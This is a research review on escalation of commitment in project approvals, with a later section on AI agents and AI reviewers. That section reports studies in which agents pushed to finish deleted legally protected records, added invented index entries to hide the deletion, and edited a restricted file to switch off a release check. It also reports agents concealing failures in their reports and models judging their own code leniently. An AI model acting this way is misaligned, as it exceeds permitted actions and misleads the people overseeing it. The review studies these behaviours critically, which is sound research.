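A single decision to continue isn't enough to tell whether the manager is patient or escalating. One test is whether past spending still affects the decision once the manager has stated the expected benefits, the remaining cost and the exit cost. Any useful information in past spending should be reflected in those estimates. So if higher past spending changes the decision while the estimates and the alternatives stay the same, the manager is responding to the sunk cost itself.

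Researchers can compare people who have already spent different amounts, but an office has only one spending history, so the most useful thing to observe there is what the manager does when the awaited news arrives. A manager who is waiting for an update should be able to say beforehand which result would make them go back. If the update fails and they go back, the wait was a reasonable gamble that failed. If they instead wait for the next update, although nothing else about the system's prospects has improved, they are escalating. Many of the brokerage's customers did something like this when they moved a loss limit they had set only hours before.

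A manager can also have a good reason to change the condition, such as an unexpected offer from the supplier to repair the system for free. That reason should also persuade someone who had spent no money on the system. If the manager never said what they were waiting for, even a complete record of the project may not show which kind of waiting it was.

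## Whether people who approve long plans are especially vulnerable

The office manager drew up the migration plan and also decides whether to end it. In many organisations, someone else decides whether to end a plan. Suppose the office's finance director authorises each $20,000 step but did not choose the new system or write the plan. As an approver, she can keep a failing migration going by continuing to sign, whatever the manager privately thinks of it.

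### Reasons to expect more or less commitment

The director takes some responsibility for the first step when she signs for it, and people tend to be slower to withdraw from decisions they are responsible for. A long plan requires her to sign repeatedly, and each new step looks smaller compared with the work already done. In a plan of 50 equal steps, the second step doubles the amount spent, while the fiftieth adds only about 2 per cent. Most of what she knows about the migration comes from the manager, who may want it to continue.

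On the other hand, the director did not recommend the supplier or promise the board that the system would work, so stopping would hurt her pride less. Other projects compete for the same money, which reminds her what else it could buy. If the migration fails, she can say with some justification that she relied on the manager's figures.

These arguments partly concern different comparisons. The director could be readier to stop than the manager but less ready than a newcomer who has approved nothing. Experiments on goals suggest that approvers may fall in between. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarises a 2024 study of 208 people by Lee and colleagues. Participants escalated most when pursuing goals they had set themselves, less with assigned goals, and least with inherited ones. Responsibility did not explain the differences.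 An approver accepts a goal that someone else proposed, which seems closer to an assigned goal than to one of her own.

### Successors who identify with the first decision-maker

People can defend an earlier decision they had no part in. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) tested whether this happens when they feel connected to the person who made it.

In their first experiment, 55 undergraduates read a version of Staw's case about a struggling company. A student called BG had invested $5 million in the company's consumer division, which then did worse than its other division. Some participants imagined what BG had thought and felt as he decided, while the others tried to stay objective. All of them then divided another $10 million between the two divisions.

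In the second experiment, a manager had hired someone who turned out to perform badly. Before learning this, participants wrote about a typical day in the manager's life, and some were told to see it through his eyes. They then took over his job and set the employee's pay rise and extra holiday. In the third experiment, economics students wrote about a time when they had worked either with others or alone, and then took over the company case from a predecessor they knew nothing about.

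| Experiment | Participants | Investment by people who felt connected | Investment by the others | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining BG's thoughts | 55 | $5.29 million | $3.87 million | 0.58 |
| Seeing the manager's day through his eyes | 54 | 0.23 (standardised) | −0.23 (standardised) | 0.59 |
| Remembering work with others | 33 | $5.45 million | $3.33 million | 0.96 |

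All three differences were statistically significant, but they are probably larger than the true effects. Even if the true effects were the size reported, three experiments with so few people would all reach significance only about a quarter of the time. The comparison groups may also have widened the gaps, because participants who tried to be objective, or who had just written about working alone, may have been unusually willing to depart from a predecessor's choice. This is less of a concern in the second experiment, where the comparison group had no special instruction.

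Gunia and colleagues think that connected successors feel a predecessor's mistake as partly their own. In the third experiment, students who had remembered working with others felt worse about themselves after seeing the poor results. This accounted for part of their extra investment, though the effect was only just statistically significant. A simpler possible explanation for the first two experiments is that someone who imagines how a reasonable person reached a decision may come to think the decision was reasonable.

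None of the participants had made the first decision, so the experiments can't show whether connected successors are as committed as the person they replace. But the experiments do weaken the argument that approvers are safe from escalation because the plan isn't theirs. A finance director who has spent months in meetings hearing the manager's reasons for each choice has had much more practice at taking the manager's perspective than these students had.

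### Managers at staged product reviews

Many companies develop new products in stages and hold a review, or "gate", before each stage. Managers at the review either fund the next stage or end the project, much as the finance director does each month.

In Schmidt's 1996 doctoral dissertation, *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, 285 business people from executive MBA programmes made decisions at three stages of a failing project. All saw the same forecasts, but those with high personal responsibility for starting the project were generally more willing to continue, as were those whose product was more innovative. Nickel and colleagues cite a 2002 article by Schmidt and Calantone for the same point about innovative products. The credibility of the information's source made no difference, which is worrying if approvers are supposed to weigh the evidence they receive.

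Commitment generally fell from one stage to the next, so these managers did respond to repeated bad news. But the effect of responsibility for starting the project did not shrink. If approving a stage made people feel as responsible as starting the project did, the two groups should have become more alike as the reviews went on. The result is slight evidence against the idea that repeated approvals make an approver something like the plan's author. Approvals may still have strengthened commitment equally in both groups, which the comparison can't rule out because both went through the same reviews.

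*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) studied a situation closer to the finance director's. About two-thirds of the participants were MBA students and the rest were mid-level managers. In the case they were given, a company could invest $2.5 million to launch an improved valve for large trucks. Some participants decided whether to launch it, with a promotion at stake, and then became the product's brand manager. Others only gave their boss an anonymous opinion of the product's prospects, worked on something else for two years, and then returned to help decide whether to keep the product.

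By then, the valve had won a much smaller share of the market than expected because of a production problem that nobody could fix. The company could drop the product and sell the equipment for a guaranteed sum well above the forecast value of continuing. Even so, 68 of 130 people (52 per cent) chose to continue. All 20 academic experts who were given the figures from an earlier version of the case chose to stop.

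People who had made the launch decision had about 2.3 times the odds of continuing. After the researchers allowed for how promising each person now thought the valve was, the odds ratio was 2.2 and no longer statistically significant. Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that people can escalate without having been involved in the first decision. That seems right, because people who had only given an opinion also continued if their first impression had been favourable. But the result doesn't rule out an effect of involvement, because the estimate hardly changed and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 6.

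The more useful finding is that participants who started out optimistic read the new figures for market share and market growth more favourably. They also gave more weight to whichever factors seemed to have improved. When they judged the product as a whole, they drew on their original overall impression as well as their updated view of each factor, although the updated views should already have included anything useful in that impression.

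Suppose the original forecast was $10 million and the sales figures alone suggest $2 million. An analyst who weights the two equally estimates $6 million. A manager who then averages that $6 million with the original forecast counts the forecast twice and gets $8 million, and would wrongly turn down an offer of $7 million to close the product.

This undermines part of the argument that approvers judge from outside. The finance director didn't write the plan, but she read the proposal and found it convincing enough to sign. She can therefore give too much weight to the original case even with no pride at stake. A newcomer who starts by reading the same proposal might also give it too much weight, though probably less if they learn the bad news at the same time.

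*Stage-Gate Escalation*, a study of how the former phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated money to projects, suggests why reviews may not correct this. It found that uncertainty made business cases hard to disprove in the early stages. By the time better information was available, people were increasingly focused on completing the project, which discouraged them from updating the case. When they did revise a case downwards, the extra attention from the organisation seemed to make the project less likely to end. One company can't establish how common this is. Managers may also have made a special effort to rescue important projects, which would explain both the attention and the persistence.

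### How earlier mistakes affect later approvals

An experienced approver has usually been wrong before, either by continuing a project that failed or by stopping one that would have succeeded. In two experiments with managers who make decisions about new products, Nickel and colleagues tested whether the kind of mistake matters.

The 126 managers in the first experiment read that they had recommended an airbag sensor at two earlier reviews and that their company had spent €15.68 million on it. Its forecasts were now below the company's targets for profit, sales and market share. Before deciding whether to recommend launching the airbag sensor, some managers read that they had supported an earlier brake sensor, which failed. Others read that they had advised against launching the brake sensor and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product.

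Managers who had wrongly held back the brake sensor were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. Overall, 47 per cent recommended continuing. Nickel and colleagues count this as escalation, but that is not entirely clear. The launch would cost another €3 million and bring in an estimated €250,000 a year. Unless that estimate already accounts for the launch cost, the company would need 12 years to recover it. That is a poor investment for most products, but missing a target is not reason enough to stop.

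The second experiment had a clearer right answer. The 176 managers first approved a promising adhesive, named it and wrote a one-sentence pitch. They then decided whether to launch a self-repairing concrete and learned, whatever they chose, that it had been a mistake. When they returned to the adhesive, continuing was worth an estimated $1.17 million, while selling the technology would bring in $1.8 million at once. Even so, 64 per cent recommended continuing. Managers who had wrongly stopped the concrete were again more committed to the adhesive than those who had wrongly launched it, by 0.7 points on the same scale.

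In this experiment, managers' own choices determined which mistake they experienced. People who generally like to continue would tend to launch the concrete and so learn that they had been wrong to continue. That preference should also have made this group more committed to the adhesive, but they were less committed. The true effect of the mistakes may therefore be somewhat larger than reported.

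Neither experiment had a group of managers who had made no mistake, so we can't tell whether wrongly continuing a project makes people quicker to stop the next one, whether wrongly stopping a project makes them slower, or both. The researchers suggest that people try to avoid repeating the regret they felt last time. Overall, though, the type of mistake did not reliably change how much regret managers expected. It did so only for some personality types, and those results need repeating.

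The high rates of continuing also don't show that approvers are more vulnerable than other people, because everyone who faced the decision had already approved the project. The managers who named the adhesive and wrote its pitch were also partly its advocates.

Wrongly continuing a project leads to an obvious failure, but wrongly stopping one usually leaves little evidence of the mistake. Approvers therefore probably remember mostly the projects they should have stopped, which should make them readier to stop others. A run of successes may make them slower to stop. Nickel and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Bragger and colleagues, with 136 people, in which earlier success delayed withdrawal from failing ventures, particularly when the feedback was ambiguous. Several good months at the start of a long plan might have the same effect.

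### People who approve AI agents' work

AI agents have made approving long plans an everyday task. These agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can present a plan for approval and, in its manual mode, request permission for individual actions.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rejection rate for requests at 7 per cent.

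People probably look harder at plans, but the two percentages don't measure how much harder. Most permission requests are for routine commands that deserve approval, and rejecting a plan may just mean asking for changes. Someone who rejects 3 per cent of permission requests will, on average, reject one or two in a long task with 50, and the important question is whether those are the right ones to reject.

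Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) stopped it. The share who stopped it was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making an automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also knew the projects weren't their own, and some may have assumed no command could do real harm. People working on their own files might do better.

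The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which repeated requests make people pay less attention. But about 83 per cent of testers missed the command even early in a session, compared with 95 per cent later, so fatigue can explain at most 12 percentage points of the later figure. It may explain less, since testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

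The experiment shows that many people fail to notice a bad request, not that they recognise one and approve it anyway. It is not evidence of escalation, because the dangerous command was unrelated to what the testers had been doing, so approving it could not rescue a failing project or defend an earlier choice.

Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point either switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. Most of them presumably wanted fewer interruptions. But a person who does this early in a long task loses the chance to object to later steps, including ones they had no reason to worry about at the time.

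### Whether approvers recognise a bad plan

The higher rejection rate for plans is reassuring only if people can tell good plans from bad ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people oversaw an agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions one at a time, and others could do both or neither. Three of the six plans were flawed.

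On average, about 87 per cent of the 127 people who could not edit plans trusted the flawed plans, and about the same percentage trusted the sound ones.

Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, however. The plan for paying a credit card bill was imperfect, but the agent still got the right result 78 per cent of the time when it worked without supervision. The plan for exchanging currency is a better test of misplaced trust, because it never succeeded unless someone edited it. It combined two transactions into one step, which made the agent leave one of them out. Between 80 and 89 per cent of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it anyway.

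People who could edit the plans were no better at judging them. They slightly improved the currency plan but made the three sound plans worse on average. Supervising individual actions clearly helped with one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, the success rate was 23 per cent with supervision and 6 per cent without. Approving a good plan therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out properly.

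He and colleagues used an agent based on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Better agents make fewer flawed plans, so people who trust every plan will be right more often, but they will still miss the flawed ones.

Taking part in the planning might even make people less critical. In Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, 30 people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. When participants could choose the step from which an AI model should revise its plan, their trust in it was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 when they couldn't. They judged 69 per cent of the plans correctly when they had this choice and 76 per cent when they didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results are only a reason to run a larger study.

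Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make careful oversight very hard. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They also point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view, as approvers normally do. Agents can also give misleading reports that conceal failures.

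Incomplete reports matter more in long plans, even when the approver is unbiased. Suppose each step has a 10 per cent chance of a serious problem, and the planner's report mentions a problem only half the time. After one clean report, there is about a 5 per cent chance of a hidden problem. After ten clean reports, the chance that at least one step has a hidden problem is about 42 per cent. An approver who takes each report at face value grows more confident as the chance of a hidden problem rises.

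The same thing can happen when people make the plans. Nickel and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Kier and colleagues, in which team recommendations made entrepreneurs more likely to persist with losing projects. The effect was stronger among experienced entrepreneurs, so experience doesn't necessarily make people more sceptical of such advice.

### Separating fatigue, misplaced trust and commitment

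Suppose the finance director signs for the third step although the estimated savings have fallen to $30,000. She may have been too tired to read the request properly, or she may have believed a misleading report from the manager. Or she may have understood that the migration was going badly and signed because stopping would make her first two approvals look foolish. Only the last of these is escalation, and we can't tell from the signature alone which one happened.

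Two comparisons would help to identify the cause.

| Cause of the wrong approval | Would earlier requests about unrelated projects make it more likely? | Would a rested newcomer with the same reports approve too? |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Yes | Probably not |
| Misplaced trust | No | Probably |
| Commitment to earlier approvals | No | Less often |

The causes can also combine. A tired director may rely more on the manager's summary, and one who is committed to the project may believe it more readily. The optimistic managers in Biyalogorsky and colleagues' experiment don't fit neatly into the table either. They had honest reasons for their first impression but kept giving it too much weight. A newcomer who had read only the latest figures would probably have done better, but one who had also read the original proposal might have made the same mistake.

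None of the studies of AI agents described above varied how many steps of a plan people had already approved while keeping its prospects the same. An experiment could do this with the records office. Every participant would see the migration after two steps, with the same remaining cost, exit cost and estimated savings. One group would have approved the first two steps themselves. A second would take over from someone else and see an identical record of the project. A third would also take over, but only after answering 50 harmless requests about a different task.

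If the first group continued more often than the second, that would be evidence of commitment to their own approvals. If the third group continued more often than the second, that would be evidence of fatigue. Frequent approval in all the groups would suggest that people had misunderstood the figures or trusted the planner to succeed despite them. The researchers could test for trust more directly by giving some people in each group the same figures from an independent source.

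Such an experiment would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of approving earlier steps, if that effect is a third of a standard deviation, like my rough estimate for responsibility in general.

### Which approvers are vulnerable, and at what point

Approvers who helped start a project are probably the most likely to escalate. In Schmidt's experiment, people with high responsibility for starting the project stayed more committed through all three reviews. A finance director who had argued for the migration before the board would be in much the same position as the manager, even though someone else wrote the plan.

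A director who only approved the plan is probably readier to stop it than the manager is. But her first impression of the proposal may still affect how she interprets bad news, and working closely with the manager may give her a reason to defend the manager's choices. Both influences can be present when she first approves the plan. There is much less evidence that each further approval makes her more committed, and commitment fell in Schmidt's experiment, which suggests that repeated bad news can outweigh any such effect.

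Her distance from the plan is most useful after the first serious bad news, while stopping is still the better choice. Earlier, she may have little evidence against the business case. Later, so little work may remain that finishing is sensible, even if she should have stopped the project before. In the records office, the third signature therefore matters most, because once the office has paid for the third step, finishing the project becomes better than abandoning it.

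People who approve an AI agent's work may face a similar decision, but among dozens or hundreds of small requests. They may have little pride in the task and no wish to defend their earlier approvals. On present evidence, inattention and misplaced trust seem to be greater dangers for them than escalation. The request that makes the work too hard to reverse may look like all the others, and they could approve it without realising that they were giving up the chance to turn back.

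## Whether AI planners and reviewers escalate too

The finance director could ask an AI model to check the manager's request for a third step. A model that ignored the $40,000 already spent could point out that going back is $20,000 cheaper, even if neither the manager nor the director wanted to hear it. But an AI agent might also be running the migration. If that agent prioritizes finishing, it may keep proposing the next step and describe the slow searches as a problem that the remaining steps will solve.

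Language models have no salary or reputation to protect, but they learn from human writing, much of which praises finishing what one has started, so they might escalate commitment anyway.

### Staw's experiment with a language model

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's case to o4-mini, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. In half of the 2,000 trials, the model chose which division got the first $10 million, and in the other half it inherited a predecessor's choice. In every trial, it then saw good or bad results and divided another $20 million.

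| Amount given to the division funded first | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| Inherited choice | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Staw's students gave a failing division $13.0 million when they had chosen it themselves. In the same position, the model gave $4.65 million, about a third as much, and it gave slightly more, $5.18 million, when it had inherited the choice. Staw's evidence of self-justification was an interaction that self-justification predicts will be positive. For the model, that interaction was (4.65 − 14.41) − (5.18 − 14.19), or −$0.75 million.

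Barkett and colleagues call this "rational divestment". It isn't escalation, but always moving money to the division with the better recent results could also be a mistake. The small gap between the model's own choices and inherited ones may not come from responsibility for the first choice. The researchers told the model that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement, but only when it had made the first choice itself. That warning could have made it more cautious about a failing division.

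In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice president who already had a plan for the $20 million, much as an AI reviewer would. After bad results, it supported reinvesting in the failing division in none of 500 trials, but it supported moving the money to the other division in only 63 of 500. If both plans were equally common, an objection from o4-mini would mean a 53 per cent chance that the plan was to reinvest, so the vice president would learn almost nothing from it. After good results, o4-mini supported moving money away from the successful division 86 per cent of the time and leaving it there 6 per cent of the time, the opposite of what it did when it allocated the money itself.

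Escalation did appear in the other two studies. In one, two AI agents exchanged three rounds of messages after bad results. They escalated in 46.2 per cent of trials when one was the vice president and the other only advised, and in 99.2 per cent when they decided as equals. The equals may have settled on the first proposal because neither had the job of objecting. But the study had no trials in which the earlier results were good or someone else had made the first investment, so it can't show that the earlier investment caused the escalation. The reported figures are also inconsistent, because the average allocations listed for the two groups repeat their escalation rates and don't match the overall average.

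In the final study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years. The executive was getting divorced, had a child's college fees to pay, and held stock options whose value depended on the division. On average, the model gave that division 68.95 per cent of a $50 million budget.

A model instructed to play an attached executive should act like one, and the study had no comparison group with a less attached character. The stock options also gave the executive a selfish reason to support the division, regardless of past spending. The result is therefore better evidence about role-playing than about escalation, but it is still a reason not to tell an AI planner that it owns a project and is proud of it.

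All four studies used one model, which is now well behind the best ones. Three of them used a case that many textbooks describe, so the model may have recognised the experiment and given the answer that textbooks recommend.

### Newer tests and less familiar tasks

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether familiarity with the sunk-cost experiment affects the decisions of gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The prompts used either a textbook scenario or invented projects, named the experiment only some of the time, and gave the model different personalities. In all 12 combinations, mentioning past investment changed the share of decisions to continue by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. Bose also cites earlier tests of eight models that found weak or negligible effects.

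So familiarity doesn't seem to explain the missing effect in this model. But Bose always told the model that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective, which made the right answer obvious. In a separate test on judging the length of lines, the same model never went along with a group's wrong answer until Bose named the famous conformity experiment. It then did so 83 per cent of the time, so recognising an experiment can create an apparent bias as well as hide one.

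Past spending can also affect a model's probabilities even when the model chooses correctly. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. In 2,000 answers to a scenario from Arkes and Blumer and an edited version of it, Jev never chose to invest. But past spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1 per cent to 6 or 7 per cent in the original, and from zero to about 9 per cent in the edited version.

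Suppose an office's software cancels a project automatically if the model assigns at least a 95 per cent probability to stopping, and otherwise asks the manager. Past spending could lower that probability below the threshold and so leave the decision to the manager, the person most likely to continue. Some of this drop may be legitimate, though, because an unfinished project can differ from an unstarted one in more than past spending.

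Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents search small collections of made-up documents for the answer to a question. One chain of documents led to the answer and another led nowhere. Some agents began with a record of 10 searches along the dead end, and others with an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Each agent could then take 12 more actions.

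With the irrelevant record, eight of the nine models always switched to the productive documents. The dead-end record reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven models (15 points in Claude Opus 5 and 5 in GPT-5.6 Sol). It reduced switching by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next and had no effect on MiniMax M2.5.

Telling agents that the earlier work was their own rather than another assistant's had no detectable effect, which is evidence against self-justification as the cause. A sunk-cost effect is possible but unproven, because the dead-end record contained names that suggested further searches, and Xiao and Yu had told the agents to continue from where they left off. An agent could follow those leads without giving any weight to the ten searches already made. A better test would keep the leads the same and vary only how much effort the searches had taken.

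*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) also found wide differences between models, using a game adapted from research on people. Players fill nets with one kind of sea animal and lose what they have collected if they change to another, although changing is often worthwhile. GPT-5 stuck with poor goals for longer than people did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 40 games, changing its goal once in each of 10 games and never in the other 30. A fuller net is also closer to completion, so the game can't separate a sunk-cost effect from a completion effect. Because models differ so much, an office that wanted an unbiased AI reviewer would have to test the particular model it planned to use.

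### Agents that break rules to finish

A planner can add to the pressure on an approver even if it ignores past spending. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three tasks that they could finish only by breaking the rules. In one, an agent had to bring a store of records below a size limit, but the store was still too large after the agent had deleted everything it was allowed to. It could stop and report the problem or delete records that the law required the organisation to keep. The other two tasks were to release software that lacked the necessary approval and to share customer details that a privacy policy protected.

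Some agents received an extra instruction to finish the task, and up to six reminders if they tried to stop early. With no user present, these prompts raised the rate of rule violations from 29.2 to 58.3 per cent across four models. The rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only commercial model, rose from zero to 27.1 per cent. The agents' standard software already included instructions to keep working, so the total effect of such instructions may be larger.

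Some agents switched off a release check by editing a file that only the release manager was supposed to change. Another agent deleted protected records and then added invented entries to the index, which would have fooled anyone who checked only that the entries existed.

Lee and colleagues also added scripted users who sent a message whenever the agent finished a step or tried to stop. The table gives the results for the three open-weight models.

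| Extra push to finish | User | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 38.9% |
| Yes | None | 68.8% |
| Yes | Expressed trust and told the agent to carry on | 65.3% |
| Yes | Said only to continue | 48.6% |
| Yes | Gave no response | 47.2% |
| Yes | Asked for the reasons behind the last action | 41.7% |

The questioning user never mentioned the rules and approved the next step once the agent had answered. Asking for reasons therefore seems to have changed what the agents did, even though nobody judged their answers. The benefit depended on the task. In the stored-records task, the violation rate was 20.8 per cent with the questioning user and 66.7 per cent with the trusting one, but in the customer-details task it was 33.3 per cent with both.

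These results show agents persisting in trying to finish, not a sunk-cost effect. Lee and colleagues varied how hard they pushed the agents to finish, but not how much work the agents had already done. An agent that had done almost no work would still have had a reason to break the rules, because it was told to finish. The behaviour may count as escalation in the broad sense, because the agents kept going after they had reason to know they could not finish properly.

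Developers can remove an instruction to persist more easily than a manager can give up pride in a decision. But they have a reason to keep it: on a separate set of difficult problems, the instruction raised the share of attempts with a valid solution from 60 to 79 per cent. This kind of persistence can also give an approver less warning than human escalation does. An agent that deletes the only copy of a record makes its work irreversible in one step, without any gradual build-up of commitment.

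### When an AI reviewer is likely to help

Asking the planner to review its own work is risky. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions in different settings. The models were often more lenient when the action appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, ratings ranked working code above faulty code 99 per cent of the time in a new conversation and 92 per cent of the time when the code came from the model's own earlier turn. In another, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code if they had just written it.

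Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Xiao and Yu's agents likewise did not respond to being told whose work they were continuing. The leniency was also weaker when another model had done the work, so a reviewer should probably be a different model in a new conversation. Giving the reviewer the planner's whole record could still bias it towards the planner's approach, but leaving the record out could hide useful evidence, such as earlier steps that cost double the quoted price.

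Warning a model about bias may not be enough. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts meant to reduce bias made three older models slightly less accurate on a group of judgement tasks. These included sunk-cost problems, but the study pooled them with several other kinds.

Even good advice helps only if the approver takes it in. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) asked 3,793 British and American adults to imagine organising a club meeting. In the scenario, they had already booked a hotel room when a library offered a better room for free. Some had paid a non-refundable $300, while others had paid a $30 deposit and still owed $270. Without AI, the share who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher among those who had paid in full. When AI advice appeared by default, the gap was 16 points. AI help that people had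 to ask for made no significant difference, and neither did an AI that only encouraged them to reflect.

The 13-point improvement is encouraging but uncertain. About 30 per cent of the people shown advice by default dropped out, compared with 6 per cent of those without AI, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient. The $270 still owed was also a future cost, which gave the deposit group an extra reason to leave the hotel. The benefit did not carry over to a later question that people answered without AI.

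An AI reviewer is most likely to help the finance director if she gets its advice before she signs and it has not been told to get the migration finished. It also needs figures for the savings, the remaining cost and the exit cost from someone other than the planner, because a reviewer given only a misleading report may well approve the third step too. Before relying on it, she should test it on projects that deserve to continue as well as on failing ones. o4-mini never supported putting more money into failing projects, so a test on those alone would have made it look like a perfect reviewer.

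## What makes stopping more likely

A good reviewer, human or AI, can tell the finance director that going back is cheaper, but she still has to act on the advice. Researchers have tried to make stopping easier by changing who decides and what that person risks, or by setting the conditions for stopping in advance. They tested most of these remedies only on failing projects, so a remedy that made people stop every project would have looked as good as one that made them stop only the failing ones.

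### Replacing the person responsible

In 1987 Staw and Ross advised companies to bring in a new decision-maker partway through a project, because a newcomer has no earlier decision to defend. They also suggested telling the original decision-maker that the choice had been sensible at the time, so that stopping would feel less like a personal failure.

Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested both ideas on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. In a case that the firm's management helped to write, a division had set aside $100,000 to win a sale and had spent $60,000 of it when a competitor looked likely to win instead. Spending the other $40,000 would give a 20 per cent chance of recovering the whole $100,000. Continuing would therefore lose $80,000 on average, while stopping would lose $60,000.

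Some participants read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and others read that a predecessor had. The case either praised the judgement of whoever had authorised it, or criticised that judgement and called the result a possible disaster. Participants then chose whether to continue and gave the lowest chance of success at which they would continue.

| First decision | Feedback | Chose to continue | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
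|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Reassuring | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29% |
| Own | Critical | 9 of 29 (31%) | 49% |
| Predecessor's | Reassuring | 11 of 28 (39%) | 41% |
| Predecessor's | Critical | 15 of 30 (50%) | 40% |

A new decision-maker helped only when the feedback was reassuring. Reassurance itself backfired, because it made the people responsible much more willing to continue.

The correct answer for the last column is 40 per cent, the chance at which spending $40,000 to try to recover $100,000 breaks even. On average, newcomers gave almost exactly that figure, while reassured managers accepted worse odds and criticised managers demanded better ones. Individual answers varied a lot, however, and 45 per cent of the newcomers continued at odds of 20 per cent.

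Dunegan and colleagues conclude that a firm can keep the original manager and describe disappointing results harshly. This overlooks that real managers who expect harsh criticism have a reason to hide bad figures, whereas the experiment gave participants accurate ones. The wording of the options also changed with the feedback. Reassured participants could "save" $40,000, while criticised ones had to "accept a loss" of $60,000, so the praise may not be the whole cause of the difference between the groups' choices.

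Later evidence on replacing the decision maker is also mixed. In *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) repeated and extended Staw's experiment. In the first of their two experiments, they found no evidence that the effect of replacement was stable over time, possibly because a successor who approves the next step soon has their own decision to defend.

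A successor may also agree with the original choice. Promoting the office manager's deputy would achieve little if the deputy had also wanted the new system, assuming preference matters as much as *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) suggests. It might also fail if the two were close, since Gunia and colleagues found that successors who identify with their predecessor are more likely to continue what the predecessor started.

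Replacement also has drawbacks. A newcomer needs time to learn the project, and exit may become more expensive in the meantime. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, question whether firms need to replace anyone when a project is a real option, meaning that an early payment lets the firm decide later whether to go further. At banks, new chief executives recognised more bad loans but also cut lending, which suggests that replacement can change behaviour without always improving it.

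### Making failure less threatening

Simonson and Staw compared six techniques in *Deescalation strategies* (1992). Pala, Vriens and Vennix summarise the results in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*.

| Technique | Effect on funding after bad results |
|---|---|
| List the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No clear reduction |
| Set minimum targets that, if missed, will lead to a change of policy | Reduced |
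| Ease people's worries about justifying themselves | Reduced |
| Tell people that their decisions are a reliable sign of their ability | No clear reduction |
| Judge people on how they make the decision | Reduced |
| Judge people on how their first investment turns out | Increased |

The pattern fits self-justification well. People judged on the outcome of their first investment need it to recover, but people judged on their reasoning can be judged well for admitting that it has failed. Careful thought alone did not seem to help, perhaps because someone with a motive to continue can list many advantages of doing so.

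But the results on accountability may not be reliable. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, kept their materials and procedure as close as possible to Simonson and Staw's and did not find the effects. They then ran a second experiment that made people feel more accountable than the original had, but the replication as a whole failed. Judging managers on their reasoning may still be fairer than judging them on luck, but there is little reason to expect it to make them stop.

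The replication tested accountability, so it isn't evidence against easing people's worries. The result from the engineering firm is, because reassurance made managers there more persistent. Both findings may hold if the kind of reassurance matters. Telling a manager that a failed migration won't affect their pay removes a reason to continue, but praising their judgement may give them a reason to trust their hunch that the project will recover.

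### Settling in advance when to stop

A project can also continue because nobody has said what would count as failure. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five decision aids on senior executives, who showed a strong bias towards keeping failing new products. Neither better information nor stopping rules the executives set for themselves at launch greatly reduced the bias. According to Pala and colleagues, the two most effective aids were a stopping rule set in advance for the executives and giving the later decision to someone else.

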